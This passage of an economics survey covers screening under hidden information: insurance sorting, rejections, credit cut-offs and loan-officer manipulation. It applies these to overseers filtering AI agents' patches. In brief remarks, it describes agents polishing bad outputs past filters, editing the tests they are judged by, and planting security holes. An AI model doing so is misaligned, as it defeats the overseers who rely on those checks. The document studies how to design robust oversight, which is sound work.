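Under this assumption, the benefit of using reports approaches zero as differences in gaming ability grow. The best hiring rule approaches ranking applicants by their records alone, which Qian and Yu call strategic feature collapse. This result holds for every rule, including rules that let applicants choose between different chances of being hired.

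The proof compares two applicants with the same record, one whose latent quality is higher by 1 and one whose gaming ability is higher by *D*. If the stronger applicant had a much better chance of being hired, the better gamer would copy that applicant's report. If the cost of exaggerating is the square of the ratio of exaggeration to gaming ability, the stronger applicant's chance can be higher by at most 1/*D*². That is 25 percentage points when *D* is 2 and one point when *D* is 10.

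This effect does not arise if AI lets every applicant exaggerate by the same extra amount, because the employer can raise its requirement to match. The polishing example has a worse outcome partly because the overseer keeps the same filter as polishing gets easier.

Qian and Yu also propose a two-track rule that recovers part of the loss. The employer raises the cutoff for records slightly and hires applicants above it without asking for a report. This makes room for some applicants below the cutoff, who can qualify by submitting a report that meets a very high requirement.

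To see why the second track works, suppose latent quality ranges from 0 to 1 and gaming ability is spread evenly from 1 to 10. Applicants will exaggerate by up to their gaming ability to get the job. If the requirement is 10.75, even the best gamer needs a latent quality of at least 0.75, so everyone who qualifies is good. But hardly anyone qualifies, because even an applicant with the highest latent quality needs a gaming ability of at least 9.75, which fewer than 3% of applicants have. The requirement still excludes good applicants who are bad at gaming.

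When gaming ability varies widely, and under some further technical conditions, the two-track rule gains nearly as much from reports as any rule can. The gain is small. In one of the paper's examples, hiring on records alone produces a value of 1.375, and the best use of reports adds only about 0.01 divided by the spread of gaming ability. The second track relies on gaming ability having an upper limit among applicants with similar records.

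Qian and Yu construct a case in which applicants spend almost the full value of the job on their reports, but the employer hires exactly the people it would have hired from their records alone. The employer would lose nothing by dropping the report requirement, but it has no reason to because it doesn't pay for the reports. An overseer who demands elaborate evidence with every patch could waste operators' computation in the same way.

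For AI agents, the counterpart of a work history would be the operator's past record or results from tests the agent can't influence. Falling back on these would disadvantage new operators, who have no record.

### If gaming ability and quality are correlated

The independence assumption may well be wrong. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers and lower-quality applicants most, although those studies don't test the assumption directly. Among AI agents, the correlation could be positive or negative. A more capable model may write better code and also be better at getting bad code past a reviewer, while an operator that saves money on quality may spend more on polish. Frankel and Kartik give similar examples of both. Students from richer families may get both better schooling and more help with test preparation, while sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their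 products.

If better applicants are also better at gaming, a high report is good evidence even when it results from gaming. The collapse then need not happen, and an employer who looked only at records could discard useful information. In the extreme case where the best gamers are exactly the best workers, reports could rank everyone correctly.

If worse applicants are better at gaming the filter, high reports may come mostly from weak applicants. The employer can't respond by favoring modest reports, because anyone can easily submit one. The second track would also admit fewer people, since it requires both high latent quality and great gaming ability.

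A negative correlation can make commitment much more valuable. Frankel and Kartik describe extreme cases in which an overseer who keeps updating the weight does hardly better than one who ignores the score, while an overseer who commits to the best weight makes almost no error. Their advice can reverse if the overseer values gaming ability itself. A college might want students who are good at preparing for tests, and if it values this enough, it should give test scores more weight rather than less.

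### Insurance contracts that make customers sort themselves

So far, all agents with the same observable record have faced the same filter. Offering them a choice of filters can reveal more about them. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, consider customers who know whether their risk of an accident is high or low, and insurers who don't. Each policy sets both a price and an amount of cover. In the only possible equilibrium, high-risk customers buy full cover, and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a lower price per dollar of cover. High-risk customers are more likely to need the cover that the cheaper policy leaves out, so they don't switch to it.

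For example, suppose each customer has $100 and could lose $75 of it, with a probability of 50% in the high-risk group and 20% in the low-risk group. Their satisfaction rises with the square root of their income, which makes them averse to risk. The high-risk group pays $37.50 for full cover. Insurers can offer the low-risk group only about $13 of cover, at a price of about $2.60, because the high-risk group would switch to a policy with more cover at the same rate. The sorting therefore makes only low-risk customers worse off. High-risk customers are no better off than they would be if the low-risk group did not exist.

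A single policy for everyone can't last, because a competitor could offer slightly less cover at a lower price and attract only the low-risk customers. The pair of separate policies may not last either. If few customers are high-risk, an insurer can attract everyone with a shared policy that costs the low-risk group little extra and gives them much more cover. In the example, this happens when fewer than about 15% of customers are high-risk. The market then has no equilibrium, since competitors can undercut the shared policy too. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018) show in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can also choose what information to disclose.

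An overseer that is the only client has no competitors to undercut its terms. But it can't sort agents this way with a single accept/reject filter, because agents can only take or leave the one contract. Submitting reveals that an agent expects to gain, but everyone who submits faces the same test for the same reward. A second filter on the same terms wouldn't help, since every agent would choose the looser one.

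### Menus of tests

The filters' terms have to differ so that different agents prefer different filters. Suppose careful agents produce bad outputs 10% of the time and careless agents 50% of the time. Acceptance is worth 10 to an agent, and no agent has an outside option. The overseer offers a lenient filter that accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones for a fee of 5, and a strict filter that accepts 70% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones for a fee of 3.3.

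A careful agent gains 3.3 on average from the lenient filter and 3.1 from the strict one, so it chooses the lenient filter despite the higher fee. A careless agent gains 0.5 from the lenient filter and 0.7 from the strict one, so it chooses the strict filter. The table compares what the overseer accepts when it offers both filters with what it accepts when it offers only one of them at the same fee, assuming each group submits 100 outputs.

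| Filters offered | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Accepted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient only | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| Strict only | 98 | 6 | 94% |
| Choice of either | 116 | 7 | 94% |

The choice gives the overseer about the same accepted quality as the strict filter alone, with 18 more good outputs.

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) works out when such menus are possible. Each contract in the model combines a test threshold, a reward and an upfront cost, and each agent knows only the probability that its proposal is ineffective. The paper proves that a suitable menu leads every agent to choose the threshold the overseer would have picked for it if the overseer had known that probability. The overseer doesn't need to know the mix of agents in advance, and the menu can cost the overseer almost nothing more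 than a single contract would. If the overseer can't adjust the rewards, however, the properties of the test limit which types of agent the overseer can separate.

In this model, agents can choose a filter but can't influence its result. If they could game the filters, the sorting could break down. For example, if polishing raised the lenient filter's false-accept rate from 20% to 60%, both groups in the example would choose that filter. The overseer would accept 126 good outputs and 36 bad ones, and the share of accepted outputs that are good would fall to 78%. Even an agent that knew its output was bad would profit by 1 on average. The filters on a menu therefore need to be hard to game, especially the lenient ones.

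### Certification as a sorting device

An overseer can also screen the agents themselves, by certifying those that meet a standard. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies this to AI agents that act inside a person's online account, for example by comparing products and buying them. Under the proposal, a platform could not block a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it could still refuse uncertified ones. To get an agent certified, its provider would have to invest in safeguards such as audit logs and limits on data collection.

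Providers differ in how much it costs them to meet the standard. If those with lower costs gain more from certification, only providers with costs below some cutoff get certified. This is Spence's condition again, but here it sorts providers by compliance cost. It sorts them by quality only if the providers with low compliance costs also have agents that do good work.

The standard also has to be strict enough to limit risk, but not so strict that providers don't bother to qualify. In the paper's simulation, which uses illustrative values rather than estimates, total welfare is 8.78 if the platform can block any agent, 8.99 if users can authorize any agent, and 9.86 with the best certification standard. Certification beats both alternatives over only about 17% of the range of standards that Zhang and Xu tried. Even the best standard requires more investment than providers would make without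 further help, such as subsidies.

Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026), in *Optimal Simple Ratings*, find that a pass-or-fail rating captures at least half of the welfare gain from revealing sellers' exact quality, for a broad class of quality distributions that includes the bell curve. Five grades typically capture more than 90%. An overseer who can grade agents reliably may therefore gain a good deal from adding a few categories to "accept" and "reject".

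Zhang and Xu warn that certification can become a mere barrier to entry if the standard is needlessly expensive, opaque or discriminatory, or if the platform controls it without outside review. For instance, a large fixed fee could drive out small providers with good agents while large providers with worse agents can afford it. Zhang and Xu recommend that certifiers publish their standards and update them regularly, that platforms give evidence when they refuse an agent, and that providers have a right to appeal.

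## Insurance records: who buys and who is rejected

Screening models assume that people act on what they know about their own quality. Insurance records can be used to check this, because insurers record each customer's characteristics at the time of sale, how much cover they bought and what they later claimed. Insurers also use accept/reject filters, refusing to sell at any price to people with certain medical conditions, and surveys have measured how much those people know about their own risk.

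### The positive-correlation test

*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanie, 2000) sets out a simple test for private information, which checks whether customers with more cover claim more than others who look the same to the insurer. Older people, for example, may buy more health cover and also claim more, but the insurer knows their age and can charge for it, so the test has to compare people of the same age. If people with more cover still claim more than others of the same age and with the same medical history, they may have known something the insurer did not.

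The test cannot distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard, since people with fuller cover may also claim more because each doctor's visit costs them less.

Finding no correlation is also ambiguous, because it could mean that customers know no more than the insurer or that several kinds of private information cancel out. Results differ between markets and sometimes within one. Chiappori and Salanie found no correlation in car insurance, but *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, later reported a positive one in a French dataset.

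Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry (2008), in *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets*, reviewed the evidence on five US insurance markets and tried to explain it by how cautious people are. To measure caution, they used a national survey of older Americans that recorded whether people smoked, drank heavily, had dangerous jobs, used preventive health care and wore seat belts. Cautious people were generally more likely to have each of the five kinds of insurance, but whether they were cheap to insure depended on what the policy covered.

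| Market | Usual finding | Cost of insuring cautious people |
|---|---|---|
| Acute health care | Adverse selection | No clear pattern |
| Annuities (income for life) | Adverse selection | Higher |
| Life insurance | None or advantageous | Lower |
| Long-term care (mainly nursing homes) | None or advantageous | Lower |
| Medigap (costs that public Medicare leaves unpaid) | None or advantageous | No clear pattern |

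People who always wore a seat belt were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have life insurance and 4.8 points less likely to die between 1992 and 2002. This improves a life insurer's pool, because the insurer pays out when customers die. Seat-belt wearers were also 3 points more likely to have an annuity, which worsens an annuity provider's pool, because the provider loses money on customers who live a long time.

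Cutler and colleagues cite other research which found that people with higher cognitive ability were both more likely to buy Medigap and cheaper to insure, a pattern that caution doesn't explain.

### High-risk buyers and cautious buyers

Private information can exist even where the positive-correlation test finds no link between coverage and risk. *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) showed this for long-term care insurance in the US. Some people bought it because they knew they were likely to need care, and others because they had a strong taste for insurance. The first group was riskier than insurers expected and the second group less risky, so people with more insurance were no riskier overall.

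Suppose half of the buyers have a 30% chance of entering a nursing home and the other half have a 10% chance, for an average of 20%. If people without insurance also average 20%, a test for correlation between having insurance and entering a nursing home will find none, even though half of the buyers cost the insurer three times as much as the other half.

An earlier version of the study, *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium* (2003), describes the evidence in detail. Finkelstein and McGarry obtained records of every individual policy that a large insurer sold from 1997 to 2001. After adjusting for the insurer's risk rating, customers with more generous policies were no more likely than other customers to stay in a nursing home for at least 100 days. In a survey of older people, those with insurance were no more likely than those without it to enter a nursing home over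 five years.

The survey also asked people to estimate their own chance of entering a nursing home. Their estimates predicted who entered one, even after Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for what an insurer would have known. People who gave higher estimates were also more likely to have insurance, which on its own would have made the insured group considerably riskier than the uninsured group. Cautious people offset this effect because they bought more insurance and used nursing homes less.

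### What rejected applicants know

*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren 2013) studies the people whom insurers refuse to cover. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest US health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual policies. Many rejected applicants would never make a claim, and the law generally allows insurers to charge riskier customers more, so it is puzzling that insurers reject these applicants instead of quoting them a higher price.

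Hendren argues that these people are rejected because they know too much about their own risk. An insurer can see that someone has had a stroke, but it can't easily see whether their children will look after them or whether they will keep up with physical therapy. Both affect their chance of entering a nursing home. A high premium would appeal mostly to stroke patients who expect to need a nursing home, and the insurer would lose money on them.

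The argument can be made exact. Let *p* be a person's chance of a loss. For each dollar that a policy adds to their income after a loss, the fair price is *p*/(1 − *p*) dollars off their income if there is no loss. But everyone at greater risk would want the same policy. If people with a risk of *p* or more have an average risk of *q*, the insurer has to charge *q*/(1 − *q*) to break even. The person with risk *p* therefore pays the fair price multiplied by

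[*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

The amount by which this ratio exceeds 1 works like a tax on insurance. Hendren calculates the tax at each level of risk and calls the lowest value the implicit tax. If nobody is willing to pay more than the implicit tax, insurers cannot sell any policy or menu of policies without losing money.

For instance, suppose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For someone with a 50% risk, the fair price is $1. People at or above that level have an average risk of 75%, so the insurer has to charge $3, a tax of 200%. For someone with a 90% risk the tax is 111%, and it never falls below 100%, so the market can exist only if people will pay more than double the fair price. In the two-group model of Rothschild and Stiglitz, by contrast, insurers can always sell fairly priced cover to the high-risk group, because nobody is riskier.

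To estimate the tax, Hendren used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Respondents gave their percentage chance of moving to a nursing home within five years, of having health problems that limited their work within ten years, and of living to a certain age. Later rounds recorded what happened.

Hendren then worked out whom insurers would reject, using the rules of 18 of the 27 largest long-term care insurers, several sets of rules for disability and life insurance, and interviews with staff who apply them. Long-term care insurers reject people who have had a stroke or need help with everyday activities, and everyone over 80. Disability insurers reject people with back conditions, severe obesity or psychological conditions, and life insurers reject people who have cancer or have had a stroke. When the survey lacked the detail to classify someone, he put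 them in a separate "uncertain" group.

People's answers are not exact probabilities, and many said 0, 50 or 100. Hendren therefore first tested only whether the answers helped predict what happened, after controlling for the information insurers use to set prices. In all three markets, the answers did help for people insurers would reject. He could not detect any private information among people insurers would accept. He then modeled the errors in people's answers to estimate the implicit taxes.

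| Type of insurance | Suffered the loss: rejected group | Suffered the loss: accepted group | Implicit tax: rejected group | Implicit tax: accepted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 22.5% | 5.2% | 82% | 16% |
| Disability | 44.1% | 11.5% | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 57.2% | 27.3% | 42% | 35% |

None of the implicit taxes for the accepted groups is statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the difference between the two groups in life insurance.

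An implicit tax prevents trade only if it is more than people would pay above the fair price. For long-term care, Hendren cites research suggesting that most 65-year-olds would not pay more than 60% above the fair price, well below the implicit tax of 82%. The evidence that the tax prevents trade is weaker for disability and life insurance. Estimates of what people would pay for extra disability insurance range from 46% to 109% above the fair price, so some workers might accept the 66% tax. Hendren had no good estimate for life insurance, but he calculated that people would pay about 37% above the fair price if a loss cut their spending by a tenth and they were moderately averse to risk.

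Insurers also reject healthy people over 80, which provides another test of Hendren's explanation. He found that healthy people's answers began to predict nursing-home use at around the same age. By this measure, a healthy 81-year-old had about as much private information as a 70-year-old who had had a stroke. The estimates for individual ages are imprecise, but the timing fits his explanation well.

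Moral hazard could also have made people's answers predictive, if those who already had insurance expected to use more care. Hendren's results for long-term care barely changed when he excluded people who had long-term care insurance or were on Medicaid, the public program that pays for nursing homes for people with little money. A similar check on life insurance removed almost two thirds of the sample, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

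Hendren suggests that sick people have more private information because illnesses vary in many ways that insurers can't observe, while healthy people are much more alike. This would also explain why annuity providers don't reject anyone. Some sick people know that they will probably die early and can choose not to buy an annuity. But hardly anyone knows that they will live exceptionally long, so a provider can sell to ordinary healthy people without attracting a much costlier group.

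### Why the people with insurance look healthy

Hendren used the same kind of survey question about nursing homes as Finkelstein and McGarry but drew a different conclusion. Finkelstein and McGarry argued that cautious buyers hide the effect of high-risk ones. Hendren argued that high-risk people are mostly missing from the market because insurers reject them. In his data, the answers were informative only among people who couldn't buy insurance. People in Finkelstein and McGarry's sample were 79 on average, so many were probably too old to buy a policy.

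Rejections can also make it look as if sick people don't want insurance. *Testing for selection bias and moral hazard in private health insurance* found that patients with cardiovascular disease were less likely to have private cover if they also had other illnesses, and interpreted this as advantageous selection. *Risk selection into supplemental private health insurance in China* found that people in very good health were about 2 percentage points more likely to be insured than people in poor health, but cautioned that insurers might have rejected some applicants without the survey recording it. Hendren raises the same problem for research on Medigap. Medigap insurers must accept everyone for six months around age 65, but in most states they can reject people after that.

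Rejections could explain part of the link between caution and insurance, because people who use preventive care may be healthier and insurers may therefore accept them more often. But Cutler and colleagues found very similar patterns after adjusting for the characteristics that insurers use to classify risk, so caution probably matters too.

Both explanations can be true. Hendren didn't measure people's taste for insurance, and failing to detect private information doesn't prove there is none. His finding for accepted customers is most convincing in long-term care, where he had about 9,000 observations, compared with fewer than 800 in disability insurance. For long-term care, his evidence that rejections keep out the best-informed customers seems stronger than the evidence that cautious buyers happen to balance risky ones.

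### Using price changes to study marginal buyers

Another way to detect selection is to see who joins or leaves when the price changes. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen developed this method in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices* (2010). Suppose 100 employees buy a health plan at one price and cost the insurer an average of $600 each, or $60,000 in total. At a lower price, 120 buy it and cost an average of $575, or $69,000 in total. The 20 extra buyers therefore cost $9,000, or $450 each. They are cheaper to insure than the people who would pay the higher price, so selection is adverse. If the extra buyers had cost more than $600 each, selection would have been advantageous.

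This method separates adverse selection from moral hazard. Everyone in the comparison has the same plan, so any difference in average cost between the two prices must come from who bought the plan.

Einav and colleagues applied the method to Alcoa, an aluminum producer. Employees in different parts of the company did similar jobs and had the same choice of health plans, but they faced different prices, which did not appear to depend on employee characteristics that the managers setting them could see. Selection was adverse, but the resulting loss was small, at just under $10 per employee per year, or about 3% of the benefit that efficient pricing could have provided. Subsidizing the plan enough to remove the loss would have cost society about five times as much as it gained.

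Einav and colleagues warn against generalizing from one company. Their method also applies only to plans on sale, so it can't measure the loss to people unable to buy insurance at all. If Hendren is right, that loss could be much larger.

The price method and the positive-correlation test can disagree. De Donder, Leroux and Salanié (2023), in *Advantageous selection without moral hazard*, consider a price rise on a basic policy when a more generous one is available. The safest customers may switch to less cover, while the riskiest may switch to the generous policy. If enough of the riskiest leave, the basic policy's average cost falls, which is advantageous selection by the price method. Yet riskier people still have more cover, so the positive-correlation test would suggest adverse selection. This can happen even if everyone is equally cautious, because the effect depends on what other cover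 is available to the customers who leave.

### AI predictions and insurance sales

A filter also depends on the people who collect its evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial of an AI tool for insurance salespeople in China. The agency running the trial gave about half of 11,125 salespeople a prediction of how likely each potential customer was to buy, based on the customer's responses to advertisements on WeChat. The other salespeople could see the same responses but not the predictions.

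The salespeople with predictions sold 11% more policies and brought in 14% more in premiums, but adverse selection also increased. Among their customers, 1% more cover was associated with claims about 0.43% higher, after Liu allowed for price, policy type and the customer's age, sex and location. Among the other salespeople's customers, cover and claims were essentially unrelated. In the most demanding comparison, the increase was clear only for customers the AI rated as most likely to buy.

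The likely explanation is that salespeople collected less information about risk because they focused more on sales once the AI had made selling more rewarding. In this market, salespeople decide whom to turn away and guide customers in disclosing their health problems, and the insurer relies on those disclosures to accept or reject applications. The AI does not appear to have steered salespeople toward customers who wanted insurance because they were ill, since its predictions were unrelated to later claims. Liu also found no sign that the tool made customers less careful after buying.

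They had an incentive to do this because they earned commission on each sale, and the agency had punished only about 6% of them for any reason. The effect was weaker among those who sold for only a few insurers, perhaps because they had more to lose if an insurer dropped them.

The insurers' decisions could get worse without any change in their rules. A similar problem could arise if an operator uses AI to produce more patches and also supplies the test results and explanations that the overseer relies on. The operator might use the time saved to submit more patches rather than to look for faults.

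### What carries over to AI outputs

Hendren's work suggests that an overseer may be right to refuse a whole category of outputs if operators know much more about them than reviewers can find out. For example, a company might accept AI-written corrections to its documentation, where a reviewer can see nearly everything that matters, but refuse AI-written changes to its login system. Paying less for the risky changes might not help, because operators with good patches and other clients would leave first. Higher premiums don't help an insurer for the same reason.

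A rule that refuses some categories of output can look unnecessary once it is working. An overseer who studied only the accepted categories might find that operators had no useful private information and conclude that it was safe to accept everything. To test the rule, the overseer needs evidence from the refused categories. It could ask agents to estimate the chance that each output is bad, promise not to use the answers in its decisions, and then check a sample thoroughly. If the estimates predict faults that reviewers miss, the agents have private information. However, agents may not believe the promise.

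An overseer could also borrow the price method by lowering the submission fee for a random group of operators. Suppose this raises submissions from 100 to 120 and good submissions from 60 to 66. Only 6 of the 20 extra submissions are good, so the fee had mostly been keeping out bad work. If 18 of the 20 were good, the fee would have mostly been keeping out good work. The overseer would have to check rejected outputs as well as accepted ones, since the filter's errors would otherwise distort the count of good submissions.

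The direction of selection in insurance may not carry over to filters on AI agents' outputs. A policy that pays $1,000 after an accident is worth $300 on average to someone with a 30% risk and $100 to someone with a 10% risk, so at the same price the riskier customer has more reason to buy. With a filter, agents benefit from acceptance, and good agents have more reason to submit because they are more likely to be accepted. Adverse selection therefore usually requires good agents to have better outside options.

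## Credit records and experiments: cut-offs, repeated scoring and shopping among lenders

Lenders have the same problem as insurers, because borrowers often know more than the bank about whether they will repay. Credit records also show what happens after a rejection, which insurance records rarely do. A loan officer may change the figures and score the application again, or the borrower may try another bank.

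### Two theories of who borrows when terms get harsher

Raising the interest rate can backfire for a bank with more applicants than money, as Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) explain in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*. They consider borrowers whose projects earn the same on average but differ in risk. If a project fails, the borrower loses only the collateral and the bank bears the rest of the loss, but if it succeeds, the borrower keeps everything beyond the debt. Risky projects are therefore worth more to borrowers than safe ones, so safe borrowers drop out first when the interest rate rises.

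Suppose each borrower needs $100 and offers no collateral. A safe project always returns $120. A risky one returns $150 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it also averages $120. If half the borrowers are safe, a bank charging 19% gets back about $107 per loan. At 21%, safe borrowers would lose money, so they leave, and the bank gets back only about $97 per loan from the risky ones. It would have to charge them about 34% to get back $107 again.

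Stiglitz and Weiss conclude that a bank may prefer to keep its rate low and turn away some applicants, even if they look the same as those it accepts and offer to pay more. Asking for more collateral can also backfire, because the borrowers who remain may be those most willing to take risks.

De Meza and Webb (1987) reach the opposite conclusion in *Too much investment*, using different assumptions. In their model, all successful projects earn the same amount, but some are more likely to succeed. Suppose each project needs a $100 loan and returns $150 if it succeeds, good projects succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 60%, and borrowers give up $10 of other income to run a project. At an interest rate of 20%, good borrowers expect a profit of $27 and bad ones $18, so both borrow. At 35%, good borrowers expect $13.50 and bad ones $9, so only the bad ones leave, which makes selection advantageous.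 De Meza and Webb find that lenders fund too many projects, and that raising the interest rate above the market level corrects this.

In the Stiglitz–Weiss theory, the bank knows what a project earns on average but not how risky it is, while in the de Meza–Webb theory, it knows what a success would earn but not how likely success is. *Financing New Investments under Asymmetric Information* (Boadway and Keen, 2004) puts both into one model. If the bank knows neither the average return nor the payoff from success, too many long shots get loans and too few safe projects with modest returns do.

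When every accepted output earns the same reward, the filter is closer to the de Meza–Webb case. The Stiglitz–Weiss case requires bad outputs to be worth more to the agent than good ones once accepted. This could happen if an attacker plants a security hole in a patch and expects to profit from it. A submission fee might then drive away honest operators and leave the attacker.

### Separating selection from incentives

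If borrowers who pay higher rates default more, either the higher rate attracted worse borrowers or it gave the same borrowers less reason to repay. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these two effects with an experiment at a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients offering loans at randomly chosen interest rates; 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. After approving the applications, the lender unexpectedly gave some borrowers a lower rate than their letter had offered.

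Karlan and Zinman measured selection by comparing borrowers who paid the same final rate but had responded to different offers. These borrowers had the same incentive to repay, so any difference in defaults had to come from who had responded. They measured the effect of incentives by comparing borrowers who had responded to the same offer but then paid different rates. The lender also promised a randomly chosen 47% of borrowers that they would keep their low rate on future loans if they repaid on time.

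Higher offered rates attracted borrowers who defaulted slightly more, but the difference was never statistically significant. The final rate also had little clear effect. The promise of cheap future loans had a much larger effect, reducing defaults by 13% to 21% of their average level, depending on the measure.

The experiment is stronger evidence that incentives matter than that selection has no effect. The letters went to people who had borrowed from the lender before and had a good repayment history, so the lender had already screened out many bad borrowers. It normally rejected half of new applicants, and first-time borrowers defaulted twice as often as repeat ones. Karlan and Zinman also wrote to 3,000 potential new customers, but only one took out a loan. They warn that higher rates could have attracted riskier people who also planned to try harder to repay, in which case the two kinds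 of selection could have canceled out.

An overseer could use the same design with operators of AI agents. The overseer would advertise different charges for rejected patches, then waive the charge for a random group of operators after they signed up but before they did the work. Differences between operators who signed up at different charges would show selection, and differences caused by the waiver would show whether the charge made operators more careful.

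### An automatic cut-off with unlimited retries

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A computer rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected any with a rating worse than the cut-off. Loan officers couldn't overrule it, but they entered the customer's income, living costs, assets and debts, and after a rejection they could change these figures and request a new rating. They ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application, and scored one application 69 times.

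The officers had good reason to keep trying. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved earned them about 20 times as much as improving an approved loan's rating by one notch. The bank later checked a random sample of the paperwork, but its main systems kept only the last trial for each application. Officers generally didn't know that another system kept every trial.

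In January 2009, the bank became worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, but it left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of trials per application, by initial rating.

| First rating | Trials when the cut-off was 14 | Trials when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

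Under the old cut-off, the number of trials jumped between a rating of 14, the last that passed, and 15, the first that failed. Under the new cut-off, it jumped between 11 and 12. Officers also put less effort into applications that were first rated 15 or worse, which were now further from passing. About 16% of applications that failed the first trial eventually passed.

In one case from May 2009, an officer entered a request for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, so the computer rejected the request. Raising the income entered to €1,950 made no difference, but cutting the debts entered to €10,000 improved the rating to 11. The officer turned the application down anyway and changed the debts to €19,000, which failed. The officer then went back to €10,000 and made the loan. The last four trials took less than two minutes.

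### Corrections or manipulation?

That officer was clearly not correcting a typing error, but others may have been. However, loans that had gone through many trials defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating, which should not happen if the extra trials were only corrections. An increase of one standard deviation (1.63 trials) was associated with a 10–15% rise in the default rate, after Berg and colleagues controlled for the final rating and for characteristics of the customer, loan and officer.

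The difference appeared mainly at the cut-off, where changing the figures could turn a rejection into a loan. When the cut-off was 14, 12.1% of loans rated 14 defaulted within a year if they had gone through more than two trials, compared with 7.1% of the others. After the cut-off moved to 11, the default rates for loans rated 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. At better ratings, the number of trials made no consistent difference.

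Other details fit manipulation better than correction. Defaults were more common when officers ran trials in quick succession and when they had lowered the customer's recorded debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out. Increases in recorded income or assets, which required documents, had no clear effect. The first rating predicted defaults but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the edits seem to have added little real information.

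Some officers may have been choosing between reasonable estimates of an uncertain figure. But trying several estimates and keeping the one that passes will let in more bad loans, even if each estimate looks plausible.

The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread among officers. Officers who had been performing poorly manipulated more toward the end of the year. Manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' funds) by 1.5 percentage points, a large effect.

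The automatic cut-off took the decision away from officers but left them in control of the evidence. An overseer that automatically accepts patches that pass tests has the same weakness if the agent wrote the tests or can edit them. Officers ran fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers couldn't alter. Tests that the agent can't change should give similar protection.

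### Paying for volume or penalizing bad loans

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyzes an experiment at a large US bank that had always paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. In 2005, the bank switched about half of the officers in its New England division to pay based partly on how much they lent. It chose them by which personnel computer system they were on, which was unrelated to their performance.

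Officers on the new scheme approved 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 4.3% to 5.5%. For every 100 loans they would have made on a salary, they made 131, and defaults rose from about 4.3 to 7.2. If the original 100 loans were unaffected, about 9% of the extra 31 defaulted, roughly twice the usual rate.

The two groups of officers received similar applications, so the extra defaults came from how officers handled applications rather than from who applied. The approved loans looked safer than before, with better internal risk scores from the officers and slightly higher outside credit scores. The officers' own assessments counted for twice as much in the approval decision, but they did not help predict which loans would default.

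It is less clear whether the scheme was a mistake. Officers made decisions in half the time, and fewer customers withdrew after receiving an offer. Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that about 10% of the loans made under the scheme were likely to lose money, but the average loan was not. An overseer who has many uses for good patches might accept a similar trade-off.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) paid experienced loan officers in India under several different schemes to assess real applications from small businesses. A bonus for every approval led officers to approve more loans, and the loans were worse on average. Officers who earned money for repaid loans and lost money for defaults examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. But when the researchers delayed payment by three months, these officers put in no more effort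 than those who earned a bonus for every approval.

A penalty for accepted work that turns out to be bad can deter gaming that a charge for rejections can't. Suppose acceptance is worth $10 and an operator can polish a bad patch so that it always passes. A rejection charge has no effect, because the operator never pays it. But if the overseer later discovers half of the bad patches and charges $20 for each one it finds, the operator loses an average of $10 per bad patch, which cancels the reward. Cole and colleagues' result suggests that the penalty may work poorly if faults take months to appear, at least when people rather than companies pay it.

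### Independent review

Banks often keep loan officers' incentives unchanged and have someone else check their work. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers earned more when they lent more, and they could approve safer applications themselves. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary and would be blamed by colleagues if too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers never spoke to the applicants. They relied on electronic documents and on emails and calls with the loan officer.

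Berg compared loans just above and just below the threshold for review by risk managers, and also used a change in May 2009 that sent more applications to review. Both comparisons suggest that review reduced defaults by more than half. After the change, among mortgages worth 90–100% of the property's value, 4.4% of loans rated 5 defaulted within two years. Loans rated 6 were classed as riskier, but risk managers had reviewed them, and only 2.5% defaulted.

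Officers could have distorted the comparison by changing an application's figures to avoid review. Berg allowed for this by using the figures they first entered, and the results were similar.

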